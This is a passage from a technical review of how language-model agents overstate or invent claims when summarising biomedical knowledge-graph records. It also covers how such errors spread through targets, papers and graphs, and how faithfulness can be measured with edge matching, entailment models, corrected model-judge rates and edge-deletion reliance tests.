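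There appears to be no direct replication. The closest later test is by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, who measured whether rewriting a sentence changed how certain it sounded. A model judge compared each original with its rewrite without knowing which was which. Its ratings agreed with the consensus of human annotators better than the average annotator's did, although the annotators often disagreed with one another. These are the results for the largest model tested from each company:

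| Model | News rewrite: certainty changed | News rewrite: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: certainty changed | Radiology paraphrase: more certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

Newer models still misstate the certainty of findings, sometimes by understating it. When GPT-5.4 rewrote findings as news, it lowered their certainty about twice as often as it raised it. In tests on five smaller models, the share of news rewrites that changed certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9% when the models were given a set of instructions that included preserving it. The remaining changes were split roughly equally between increases and decreases.

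The two studies found different effects of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of 0 lowered the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7, and they recommend low settings. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 changed certainty more often than the usual setting. The studies measured different outcomes, but a developer can't count on a low temperature to prevent overstated claims. Belem and colleagues also checked whether models strengthen claims that match what they learned in training and found no meaningful correlation, so parametric memory alone probably doesn't explain the strengthening.

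Recent models seem to turn associations into causes less often than they add unsupported details. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 questions from clinical guidelines and support each claim with exact quotes. When the quotes did not fully support a claim, a model judge gave the reason. For Claude Opus 5, the judge found 347 unsupported additions, 40 claims with exaggerated strength, 9 that widened the population and 5 that turned an association into a cause. No model turned an association into a cause more than 5 times. But guidelines consist largely of recommendations, so they contain few associations to strengthen. The judge also gave only one reason per claim, even when a claim had two faults.

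These findings apply to graph summaries more for some errors than for others. An edge such as "Drug A inhibits Gene B" is already in the present tense and omits who or what the researchers studied, so two of the three changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted have usually happened before the agent reads the record. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may also interpret such unqualified statements more broadly than the scientists who wrote them intended.

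A paper often states its caveats in the same sentence as its finding, whereas a graph keeps them in separate fields that are easier to leave out. Studies of models summarizing text may therefore underestimate how often graph summaries lose qualifiers. These studies are reasonable evidence that models change the strength of claims, but poor evidence about joined paths, because they didn't require a model to combine two findings into a third.

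### Offering a hypothesis without presenting it as a record

Many users want a summary to go beyond the records. Someone looking for new uses of an old drug, for example, wants candidates that have no "treats" edge yet. SerenQA rewards models for finding such candidates, and Wang and colleagues note that preclinical and clinical studies would have to validate them. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a response to Peters and Chin-Yee, that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. That is a fair objection to treating every change of tense as an error, but it doesn't excuse claim 3, because a reader who wants ideas still needs to know which statements are untested suggestions.

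The agent can provide both by putting the record and the inference in separate sentences:

| Unsupported draft | What the record supports | Marked inference |
|---|---|---|
| Gene B causes Disease C | One text-mined record associates Gene B with Disease C | Hypothesis: Gene B may contribute to the disease. The record doesn't show cause or direction. |
| Drug A treats Disease C | Drug A inhibits Gene B, which one text-mined record associates with Disease C | Hypothesis: Drug A could help if the disease involves too much Gene B activity, or do harm if it involves too little. |

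Adding "may" to the draft doesn't show what supports the claim. "Drug A may treat Disease C" could describe a weak direct edge, a path or a guess. Peters and Chin-Yee found that overgeneralised summaries often contained words such as "may" and "suggests". The marked versions are more useful because they include the premise that someone would need to test.

Certain words are a warning that the factual part contains an inference. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system that drafts systematic reviews, scans its text for 12 kinds of overclaiming, including treatment advice that doesn't mention the quality of the evidence and the use of "caused" or "led to" to describe observational data. In a graph summary, "causes", "treats" and "leads to" belong in the factual part only if a retrieved edge has a predicate that supports them.

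A summary needs this wording even when it links to the records. *Semantic Bundling* (2026) describes a tool that connects each edge to the summary sentence it best supports, so users can click a sentence to see the edges behind it. If the sentence were "Drug A treats Disease C", a click could highlight R1 and R2. Both are real records, and a hurried reader could easily take them as proof, so the sentence itself has to state that the treatment is a hypothesis.

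## What happens when an unsupported association is reused

Claim 2 of the invented summary, "Gene B causes Disease C", is easy to correct when R2 appears beside it, because R2 records only an association. But people and programs often reuse the claim without R2.

### One false claim in four places

Suppose the agent's next task is to find treatments for Disease C. It assumes that Gene B causes the disease and queries the graph for every drug that inhibits the gene. The graph returns twelve curated records, and the agent reports them accurately. A checker that compares the new summary with the new records finds no errors, because the agent used the false claim to choose its query and did not state it in the summary.

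A program then ranks genes as drug targets, giving three points to a gene that causes the disease and one to a gene associated with it. Gene B moves from ninth place to second. The list contains only names and scores, so a researcher can't tell that two of Gene B's points came from the agent describing an association as a cause.

The researcher spends four months blocking Gene B in cells and sees no effect. That result could expose the error, but the researcher might blame the dose or the cell type instead. If the resulting paper still describes Gene B as a cause of the disease, software that extracts edges from papers can add "Gene B causes Disease C" to a new graph. An agent that retrieves this edge and repeats it will be accurately reporting what the graph contains.

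By then the claim appears in a summary, a target list, a paper and a graph. All four go back to R2, although they look like separate sources that agree. Agents are also unlikely to reject the claim, since they usually adopted plausible errors when Yang and colleagues planted them in tests.

*Mozi* (2026), which describes an agent system for drug discovery, makes a similar argument about real projects. If an agent picks a form of a protein unrelated to the disease, every later computation on that target is scientifically worthless, even if it runs perfectly. The paper proposes dividing the work into stages and checking the result of each before starting the next. The survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) adds that longer workflows need logs and provenance records, which would let someone trace Gene B's rank back to R2.

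*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026), written for BioPharma Dive, describes a chemistry case in which an agent was asked a routine question about whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small mistake and kept going. One case can't show how often this happens, and a wrong answer about a side effect doesn't by itself mean that a drug programme has failed.

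### Correcting a claim and rerunning the agent

In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how much false claims matter by correcting them partway through a task. Their agent, which used the model Intern-S1-Pro, tried 346 questions about proteins and failed on 141. For each failure, a second agent listed the claims in the reasoning and marked those that several independent sources refuted. A third agent chose one or more of the refuted claims and rewrote the passages containing them. The original agent then continued from that point, with everything before it unchanged. If it reached the right answer, Feng and colleagues counted the corrected claims as the root cause. If it didn't, the third agent tried other claims until it ran out of attempts.

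| Type of failure | Rescued by a correction |
|---|---|
| Right evidence, linked to the wrong answer | 33 of 68 (48.5%) |
| False factual premise | 13 of 36 (36.1%) |
| Other wrong answers | 6 of 6 |
| Endless tool calls or no answer | 13 of 31 (41.9%) |
| All failures | 65 of 141 (46.1%) |

Feng and colleagues think false premises were hardest to repair because later steps build on them. That is plausible, but with groups this small, the difference between 36.1% and 48.5% could easily be due to chance.

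The corrections also prompted the agent to reconsider its answer, because the published instructions for rewriting a passage make it say that its inference lacked support, state the corrected point and look at the choices again. An agent that reconsiders a wrong multiple-choice answer will sometimes pick the right one without new information, and several attempts make this more likely. The 46.1% may therefore overstate how many failures the false claims caused. A cleaner test would also rerun each failure with the prompt to reconsider but no corrected fact.

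The larger part of the study is a benchmark called Schema. Ten models answered 800 questions about proteins and 495 about diseases, using literature and web searches. One model extracted the claims from each agent's reasoning. Another judged them against evidence and gave a penalty of 0 for a supported claim, 0.5 for one it couldn't verify and 1 for a refuted one. Each claim also has a weight, which depends on how many edges its entity has in a graph that Feng and colleagues built from the literature:

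weight = 1 + log(1 + number of edges)

severity = sum of (weight × penalty) / sum of weights

Suppose an agent makes a refuted claim about a gene with 99 edges and a supported claim about a gene missing from the graph. With natural logarithms, the weights are 5.6 and 1, so the severity is 5.6 / 6.6, or 0.85. If the refuted claim were about the missing gene and the supported claim about the gene with 99 edges, the severity would be 0.15.

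The weights are based on the assumption that errors about well-connected entities spread further. This makes sense for a gene that hundreds of later queries might pass through, but the score doesn't track any error from one step to the next. The extraction step also removes hedges, so a clearly marked hypothesis that Gene B may cause Disease C could count as a claim that it does. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked the model judge against experts on a large scale.

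On the protein questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini were both right about 59% of the time, but their severity scores were 0.362 and 0.268, respectively. Feng and colleagues conclude from results like these that models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. But by default, their scoring covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. If the published scores used this default, they show that two equally accurate models can fail in different ways, but they contain no information about the reasoning behind correct answers.

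Some evidence from SerenQA is closer to graph summaries. Most models found more hidden answers when their own earlier descriptions were left out of the prompt, although the shorter prompts could also explain this.

### Graphs built by language models

Language models already extract edges from papers on a large scale. In *MedKGent*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to read about 10 million PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2023. The resulting graph has 156,275 nodes and 2,971,384 edges.

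For each abstract, a separate program identifies the entities, and the model then names the relations between them 50 times, with some randomness. An edge's initial confidence score is the share of the 50 attempts that produced it, rounded down to a multiple of 0.05. The system discards edges that score below 0.6. The score measures how consistently the model reads an abstract, so if the model misreads a sentence the same way every time, the wrong edge scores 1.0.

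When another abstract produces the same edge, the system combines the two scores:

new score = 1 − (1 − old score) × (1 − score from the new abstract)

Scores of 0.7 and 0.9 combine to give 0.97. An edge that barely passes the filter in each abstract, at 0.6, reaches 0.84 after two abstracts and 0.97 after four. This increase would be reasonable if each abstract were independent evidence, but four abstracts may all repeat a claim from the same study, or contain a phrase that the model always misreads. The graph also has no predicate for "no relation found", so a study that tested for the link and didn't find it can't lower the score.

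The graph keeps only one predicate for each pair of entities. If it already holds "Gene B is associated with Disease C" and a new abstract yields "Gene B causes Disease C", a language model chooses between them, taking the scores and dates into account, so the stronger edge can replace the weaker one. The published definition of "Cause" describes a positive correlation in almost the same words as the definition of "Positive_Correlate". An agent that copies "Cause" into a summary would therefore claim more than the definition supports, even though the summary matches the agent's record.

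Zhang and colleagues checked the extracted edges against the abstracts they came from. GPT-4.1 rated 85.4% of 83,438 edges as valid, and DeepSeek-V3 rated 88.1% as valid. Three doctoral students trained in medicine and computer science each rated more than 86% of a smaller set of 1,060 edges as valid. These figures include edges rated "likely correct", whose predicate could be imprecise if the abstract supported some connection between the entities. As with SemRep, an edge could also be rated valid when the abstract itself was wrong. If the models' ratings held for the finished graph, about 350,000 to 430,000 of its edges would be invalid, although merging duplicates may have changed the rate.

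Even with these errors, the graph helped models answer medical questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MedQA rose from 59.9% to 68.3% when it received edges from the graph. Each edge in the database has a score and the IDs of its source papers. The answering model apparently received neither, because the step that selects the five most relevant edges outputs only each edge's two entities and predicate.

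Zhang and colleagues also use the graph to propose treatments. If a drug is negatively correlated with a gene, and the gene is positively correlated with a disease, they infer that the drug treats the disease. This is much like the reasoning behind claim 3, although it at least requires the two correlations to have opposite signs. To score a "treats" link, they multiply the scores along each path and average the results, so a single path with two edges at 0.95 gives a score of 0.90. This score isn't the probability that the drug works, because most of the premises missing from claim 3 are also missing here.

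In the main example, the method links tocilizumab, an arthritis drug, to COVID-19 through the genes *FGB* and *TNF*, using papers published before researchers recognised the drug as a treatment for the disease. Later studies supported the prediction. This one success doesn't show how many other drugs fit the same pattern but don't work.

To complete the loop, a model's unsupported claim would also have to enter a paper and then a graph. MedKGent doesn't document this, and most of its abstracts predate the widespread use of chatbots. A graph built the same way from 2026 papers could more easily include such claims. A curator could use the stored paper IDs to find the abstract, but not the AI summary where its author found the claim.

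### Whether readers notice

A reader who spots an unsupported claim can stop it from spreading. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* warns that people may accept fluent answers uncritically, especially if they lack the time or expertise to check them. Language models may not be better than people at checking. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites the MedHalu study, in which language models detected medical hallucinations no better than laypeople.

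Experts can also disagree when they have the source in front of them. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Two of the three pairs of human raters for MedKGent had kappas of only 0.54 and 0.57.

Agreement was much higher in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, where a model reviewed 213 prescriptions and adjudicators looked for hallucinations in its warnings. Their kappa was 0.86 for the model alone and 0.81 for the model with added drug information. Agreement may have been higher because it is usually easier to tell whether a package insert lists a drug interaction than whether an abstract supports the predicate "Cause".

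Both studies probably overestimate how many unsupported claims an ordinary reader would catch, because their raters were looking for errors. A biologist skimming a summary with a citation after every sentence usually isn't checking for errors and may never open the cited records.

### Documented errors and possible harm

These studies document wrong claims and wrong answers. Such errors could plausibly harm patients or research, but measuring that harm would require tracking how a claim affected someone's decision and what happened as a result.

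The study by Kim and colleagues is closer to clinical use than most. They tested 11 models on seven medical tasks. A median of 76.6% of responses from the seven general-purpose models were free of hallucinations, compared with 51.3% from the four medical models. Asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than missing knowledge.

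If this holds for graph agents, retrieving more records won't prevent most of the remaining errors. Claims 2 and 3 of the invented summary are both causal errors made when the relevant records were available. But the proportion may depend heavily on the test. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* examined 253 wrong answers to Spanish medical and other health exams and classed 39.1% as knowledge gaps and 26.9% as reasoning errors. Those labels came from a model, no clinician checked them, and agreement with a second model was only moderate. The physicians' audits are therefore better evidence about the cases they covered.

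*Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* describes a test in which several models attributed a patient's cough to the blood-pressure drug enalapril, although the cough had started before the treatment. Enalapril can cause a cough, so a graph record of that side effect would be correct and could make the wrong explanation more convincing. Some models recommended stopping the drug. No patient followed this advice in the test, but one who did could lose a treatment they needed.

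Kim and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians. They report that 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought they could harm patients. Neither percentage is possible with exactly 70 answers, so some respondents probably skipped these questions. If the clinicians chose whether to take part, those who had seen hallucinations may have been more likely to respond. Such a survey can still establish that dozens of clinicians have encountered the problem and describe what they saw, but it can't establish what share of all clinicians have encountered it. The 84.7% figure measures opinion about possible harm, not how many patients were harmed.

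The prescription study counted errors that could matter in practice. Without added drug information, the model hallucinated for 42 of the 213 prescriptions, and 16 of these errors were drug interactions that the package insert didn't contain. With the information, the total fell to 10, but 8 of those were drug-interaction errors, mostly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs. The researchers suggest that the model may extrapolate when the information for several drugs overlaps, which is similar to joining two accurate records into a link that neither contains.

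## Measuring whether a summary is faithful to the records

To find out how often an agent's summaries contain unsupported claims, a checker has to compare each claim against the records and count the unsupported ones. The result depends on how the checker divides the text into claims and how often the checker is wrong.

### Counting supported claims

Two methods made it common to count supported statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a model's text into short statements of one fact each and reports the share that a trusted source supports. *RAGAs* (Es, James and colleagues, 2024) does the same for answers written from retrieved text, but checks each statement against that text, which is closer to measuring faithfulness.

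Scoring a graph summary takes four steps:

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Match the names in each claim to nodes in the records, so that "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" count as the same disease.
3. Test each claim against the records that the tool returned.
4. Count the results.

Two scores come out of the count:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

coverage = records correctly reported / records returned

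The draft summary in the invented example makes six claims, and the records support claims 1 and 4, so its faithfulness is 2 of 6, or 33%. It reports R1 and R3 correctly but presents the association in R2 as causal, so its coverage is 2 of 3, or 67%.

Either score alone is easy to inflate. A summary that says only "Drug A inhibits Gene B" has 100% faithfulness but 33% coverage. A summary that repeats all three records and adds ten guesses has 100% coverage but 23% faithfulness (3 of 13 claims). High coverage isn't always desirable, because a summary of 4,000 records would be too long if it repeated them all. For long results, an evaluator can first mark which records are relevant to the question and measure coverage on only those.

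Coverage here is measured against the three records the agent received. The query matched forty rows, and the draft correctly reports 5% of them, but that figure is low mostly because the tool limits how many rows it returns.

The faithfulness score also depends on how finely the checker splits the text. "Drug A, an approved kinase inhibitor, inhibits Gene B" covers the drug's approval, its class and its effect on the gene. If the records support only one of these, the sentence scores 0 of 1 as a single claim and 1 of 3 as three separate claims. Scores from two systems are therefore comparable only if the checker splits both systems' summaries by the same rules.

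Splitting a summary into claims can also change what the claims mean. A splitter for graph summaries has to keep qualifiers, labels and hedges, but the extraction step used by Feng and colleagues removes them. Statements labelled as background should not be counted.

To test a claim about the search itself, such as "No other drugs are linked to it", a checker has to see the query and the number of matching rows as well as the records. When a tool has failed and there are no records to compare, labels like those Sethi and colleagues used for honest reports and fabrications are more useful than a ratio.

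### Flawed claims and flawed summaries

A low error rate per claim can still leave most summaries with an error. If errors are independent, the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim is:

1 − (1 − error rate per claim)^(number of claims)

With an error rate of 5% and 20 claims per summary, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

| Claims per summary | 1% of claims unsupported | 5% unsupported | 10% unsupported |
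|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |

Errors tend to cluster, because one misread record can cause errors in several sentences. Suppose 100 summaries make 20 claims each, and 100 of the 2,000 claims are unsupported. The error rate per claim is 5%, but the share of summaries with an error could be 5% if five summaries contain all the unsupported claims, or 100% if each summary contains one. A study should therefore report both the percentage of claims that are unsupported and the percentage of summaries that contain at least one unsupported claim.

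Published rates often use different units. Sarabadani and colleagues counted whole answers, while a study by Asgari and colleagues, cited in *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), counted sentences. In that study, clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries and classed 44% of those hallucinations as major. If hallucinations occurred independently across sentences, about 26% of 20-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

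### Edge matching, entailment models and model judges

People are too slow to check thousands of claims, so most studies automate the third step. In exact edge matching, a program turns each claim into a subject, predicate and object, then looks for the same edge among the returned records. For claim 3, it would look for "Drug A treats Disease C", find no such edge and mark the claim unsupported. It would reject claims 2 and 5 for the same reason and would also detect a reversed edge.

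Matching can't check anything that doesn't fit into the three parts. If R1 applied only to liver cells, a claim that left this out would still match. A claim that credited R2 to several studies would also match. "No other drugs are linked to it" can't be matched because it has no edge to look up. Matching can also reject good paraphrases, such as "Drug A blocks Gene B", unless something first translates "blocks" into "inhibits". If a language model does the translating, it can hide an error by changing "contributes to" to "associated with".

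Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, use a looser kind of matching in a system called FAITH. GPT-4o extracts the claims from a medical answer, and the system matches their entities to the Unified Medical Language System, a graph of 3.4 million medical concepts. It then finds the shortest path between the two entities in each claim and compares the predicates on that path with the claim's own predicate:

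similarity = sum of each path predicate's similarity to the claim's predicate / number of edges in the path

The final score, between −1 and 1, also falls when a path is long or runs through very well-connected concepts. Twenty UK clinicians graded answers to 16 questions, and FAITH's scores correlated with their grades at 0.696. For BLEU-4, which measures how many word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer, the correlation was only 0.081. FAITH was less accurate at locating errors. Clinicians marked the worst claim in each flawed answer, and FAITH identified those claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59.

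These results are about truth, since FAITH checks claims against a whole graph instead of the records an agent retrieved. Its path scores would also be a poor test of faithfulness. For example, a path connects Drug A to Disease C through Gene B, so if "treats" had a similarity of 0.6 to "inhibits" and 0.4 to "associated with", claim 3 would have an average similarity of 0.5 and a positive score. FAITH also leaves out any claim whose entities it can't match, so an invented drug name wouldn't lower an answer's score.

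Entailment models work on ordinary sentences, so they don't need a translation into predicates. The checker gives the model the text of the records and one sentence from the summary. The model returns separate probabilities that the records entail the sentence, contradict it or do neither. An ideal entailment model would return "neither" for claim 2, because an association doesn't entail a cause.

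Williams tested how well this works on clinical trial records instead of graph edges. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized 200 trials for three audiences (healthcare providers, patients and payers), producing 1,800 summaries. A small entailment model, DeBERTa-v3-small, scored every sentence against the trial record. The faithfulness score was the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5.

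One annotator also graded 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, with a mean grade of 1.55. The entailment model's average probability had almost no correlation with those grades (−0.058). With 51 summaries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.22, so a weak relationship is possible but a strong one is unlikely.

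Williams suggests that a plausible addition can get a high entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record, but a good entailment model should class such a sentence as "neither". Another possible explanation is that the checker performed poorly. The average entailment probability was between 0.16 and 0.25 for the three models, so the checker apparently didn't detect support for most sentences, including many that probably had it. A larger entailment model might do better.

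The study then tested whether a knowledge graph improved the summaries. For each trial, a retrieval system added ten PubMed abstracts to the prompt, favouring those that the PubMed Knowledge Graph linked to the trial's drugs or diseases. The faithfulness score rose by 0.0130, so about one more sentence in 77 passed the test.

The p-value was below 0.0001, but with 1,800 pairs of summaries even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The nine summaries of each trial also shared the same record and abstracts, so they weren't fully independent. More importantly, the score didn't track the unsupported claims that the annotator found, so the gain doesn't show that the summaries contained fewer of them. The comparison also didn't isolate the graph's contribution, because it was between ten abstracts and none. A fairer test would also have included abstracts chosen without the graph.

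A model judge can use the most evidence because it can read the records, the query and the row count, and it can explain its verdict on each claim. But it may accept claim 5 because it learned the same association in training. It also can't detect what the tool output omits or obscures. The verifiers that Jeffries tested accepted every false answer when the tool's wording obscured its limits.

| Method | Errors it is likely to catch | Errors it is likely to miss |
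|---|---|---|
| Exact edge matching | Strengthened predicates, joined paths, reversed edges, added associations | Dropped qualifiers, invented scores or citations, false completeness |
| Entailment model | Direct contradictions, such as a wrong number | Plausible additions, reversed edges that reuse the record's words |
| Model judge | Most kinds, if it has the full tool output | Additions that it also remembers, gaps that the output conceals |

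Nobody appears to have compared all three methods on the same graph summaries, so the table is based mainly on how each one works. A sensible approach is to use edge matching for claims that fit the graph's predicates and a judge for the rest.

### How often judges agree

Researchers often report how well a judge agrees with a person or with another judge. The raw percentage can mislead when errors are rare. If two judges each flag 5% of claims at random, they agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

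kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two random judges, chance agreement is also 90.5%, so kappa is 0.

Agreement between judges depends heavily on what they have to decide. Kaynar and colleagues first asked two Claude models to sort 216 agent runs into detailed categories of behaviour, such as drifting from the goal or getting stuck in retries. The models chose the same category 67% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. When the models instead compared each final answer with the known correct one, they agreed on 94% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.91. Comparing one claim with one record is more like the second task, although judges have more room to disagree about the meaning of a predicate than about a number.

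Agreement between human raters isn't always higher. The clinicians who graded answers for Zhou and colleagues had a kappa of 0.64, and two of the three pairs of raters for MedKGent had kappas below 0.6. An evaluator who uses human labels as the standard should have at least two people label each claim and settle their disagreements.

High agreement between two model judges doesn't establish that either is right, because both may make the same mistake. Checking a judge's accuracy requires comparing its verdicts with human labels to measure sensitivity (the share of unsupported claims it flags) and specificity (the share of supported claims it accepts).

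*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how well GPT-5.4 could judge whether pairs of comments from peer reviews made similar points. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 0.968). A model used to judge biomedical claims would need to be tested separately on that task.

### Correcting the observed rate

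Once an evaluator knows both rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests can correct the judge's count:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of claims as unsupported, the corrected rate of unsupported claims is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%.

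Out of 1,000 claims, about 67 are unsupported, and the judge flags 53 of them. It also wrongly flags 47 of the 933 supported claims. Nearly half of its 100 flags are therefore false alarms, even though it accepts 95% of supported claims.

The same judge can also report too few errors:

| True share unsupported | Share the judge flags |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 2% | 6.5% |
| 8% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% |
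| 40% | 35% |

When fewer than 20% of claims are unsupported, the judge's false alarms outnumber the errors it misses, so its estimate is too high; above 20%, the estimate is too low. The judge also understates differences between systems. If the true rates of unsupported claims are 8% for one system and 2% for another, the judge's estimates differ by a factor of only 1.7 instead of four.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and add a confidence interval. They count correct answers instead of errors, so sensitivity and specificity trade places in their version. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

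[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/a + t² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/b] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, t is the corrected rate and n is the number of claims the judge scored. The judge's error rates come from a sample of claims that people have labelled, where a is the number of supported claims and b is the number of unsupported ones.

If the judge scored 1,000 claims and people labelled 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the 95% interval around 6.7% would run from about 1% to 13%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity, which is based on the supported claims. Labelling 400 supported claims instead of 100 would narrow the interval to between 3% and 10%, whereas labelling more unsupported claims would barely help. Lee and colleagues propose using a small pilot sample to decide which kind to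 label more of.

The correction is unreliable when the judge is very weak. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the corrected estimate becomes unstable when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault found in agents that carry out transactions for users. Depending on the specificity assumed for the judge, a reported fault rate of 10% would imply a true rate between 29% and 56%. The paper presents this range as a rough illustration, partly because it measured the judge's success by kind of fault and not by conversation turn. If such a judge reports no faults, the true rate could still be high.

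The formula also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on new summaries as on the labelled sample. These rates can change even if the topic stays the same. For example, a judge may easily spot an added gene but often miss "contributes to" in place of "associated with". If a new agent makes fewer additions but strengthens more predicates, the judge's sensitivity drops and the correction is wrong. Measuring sensitivity separately for each kind of error would reveal this but requires more labels.

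Many published scores can't be corrected in this way. The sensitivity and specificity of the judge in SerenQA, for example, are unknown.

### Deleting or changing an edge

A summary can match every record even if the model wrote it from memory. If the model learned in training that Drug A inhibits Gene B, it may write claim 1 without using R1, and the faithfulness score will be the same. But when a curator later corrects R1, a model that relies on memory will keep reporting the old relation.

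In a reliance test, an evaluator changes the records and asks the model the same question again. If the evaluator deletes R1 and the model still writes that Drug A inhibits Gene B, the claim didn't depend on R1. If the evaluator instead changes "inhibits" to "activates" in R1, a model that relies on the record will write that Drug A activates Gene B.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, built such a test from 4,028 questions about Wikidata. Each question comes with five versions of its graph and the same four answer options, one of which is "Insufficient information to answer". Their example asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. The figures are for a Qwen3.5 model that always received the graph:

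| Version of the graph | Expected answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Euro | 60.9% |
| An edge on the path to the answer deleted | Insufficient information | 54.6% |
| Plausible alternatives added | Euro | 59.3% |
| Well-connected but irrelevant entities added | Euro | 59.9% |
| Euro replaced by French franc | French franc | 42.4% |

After the deletion, the model failed to choose "insufficient information" 45.4% of the time, usually picking an answer the graph no longer supported. The true rate may be higher, since about 99% of the edited graphs contained the words "Unknown entity", which could have revealed the deletion. When the answer in the graph was false, the model chose it less than half the time.

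The deletion test also revealed a fault that testing accuracy only on complete graphs would have missed. In a separate comparison, Pham and colleagues added notes on which facts were most relevant to the question. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 69.0% on complete graphs but fell from 55.4% to 47.4% on graphs with deletions. The notes drew the model's attention to relevant facts, and it answered even though those facts were no longer sufficient.

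A similar test exists for PrimeKG. In *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, a model saw the record of an intensive-care patient and five drugs the patient had received. It had to choose the one that PrimeKG linked to the patient's condition in the way the question asked, for example as a contraindication. The researchers then tampered with the graph records for 1,244 patients:

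| Graph records given to the model | Correct drug chosen |
|---|---|
| Correct records | 57.5% |
| Deciding edge deleted | 29.9% |
| Another drug's records put in place of the right drug's | 23.7% |
| Records shuffled among the five drugs | 18.5% |
| None | 29.3% |

Deleting one edge removed almost all of the graph's benefit. The wrong drugs resembled the right one in how often doctors prescribed them and how many edges they had, so the model couldn't easily guess from those features. In a smaller test on 70 questions about participants in an Alzheimer's study, deleting the deciding edge removed only about half the benefit, so the remaining records must have contained useful clues.

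An answer can rely on an edge and still be false. The same paper reports that the model followed edges that contradicted doctors' prescribing as readily as edges that agreed with it. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) found a similar dependence on text in biomedical questions. Average accuracy was 82.4% without a document, 91.6% with a correct one and 42.5% with an incorrect one.

A reliance test needs a control, because models sometimes change their answers when only the wording or layout of a prompt changes. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) includes a good control in a test where a model judged a causal hypothesis from a graph of causes and effects. Altering the graph's content moved the answer in the expected direction in 173 of 192 cases (90.1%). Writing the same graph in a different format changed the answer in only 2 cases (1.0%), so formatting can't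 explain the first result.

Without such a control, the results can be hard to interpret. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) removed nodes, edges and longer pieces of path from a medical graph, one at a time. In the paper's example, a baby has underdeveloped lungs because missing kidneys left too little amniotic fluid, and the model must choose the term for this pattern. With the full path, the model chose "an association". Removing only the label of the path's last edge changed the answer to "a sequence", which is correct, but removing the whole edge, label included, left it as "an association". If the answer depended on the label's content, both removals should have changed it.

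Removing a piece of path had the most influence in 80 of 165 questions, removing a node in 47 and removing an edge in 38. These counts don't show how often any of the removals changed an answer.

Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions, where a change is easy to detect. For a prose summary, the checker would have to compare the claims made before and after the edit. In the invented example, deleting R2 should remove claim 2 and leave claim 1 in place. If claim 2 remains, it came from memory, and if claim 1 disappears, something besides the deleted record affected the summary. Summarizing the unedited records several times would show how much the summary varies by chance.

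### Scoring the route to an answer

Instead of editing the graph, an evaluator can record how the system produced each answer. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, call their version the Knowledge Grounded Rate. Every answer gets a weight:

| Where the answer came from | Weight |
|---|---|
| Entirely from running queries on the graph | 1 |
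| Partly from the graph, with the model filling in the rest | 0.5 |
| Entirely from the model's memory | 0 |

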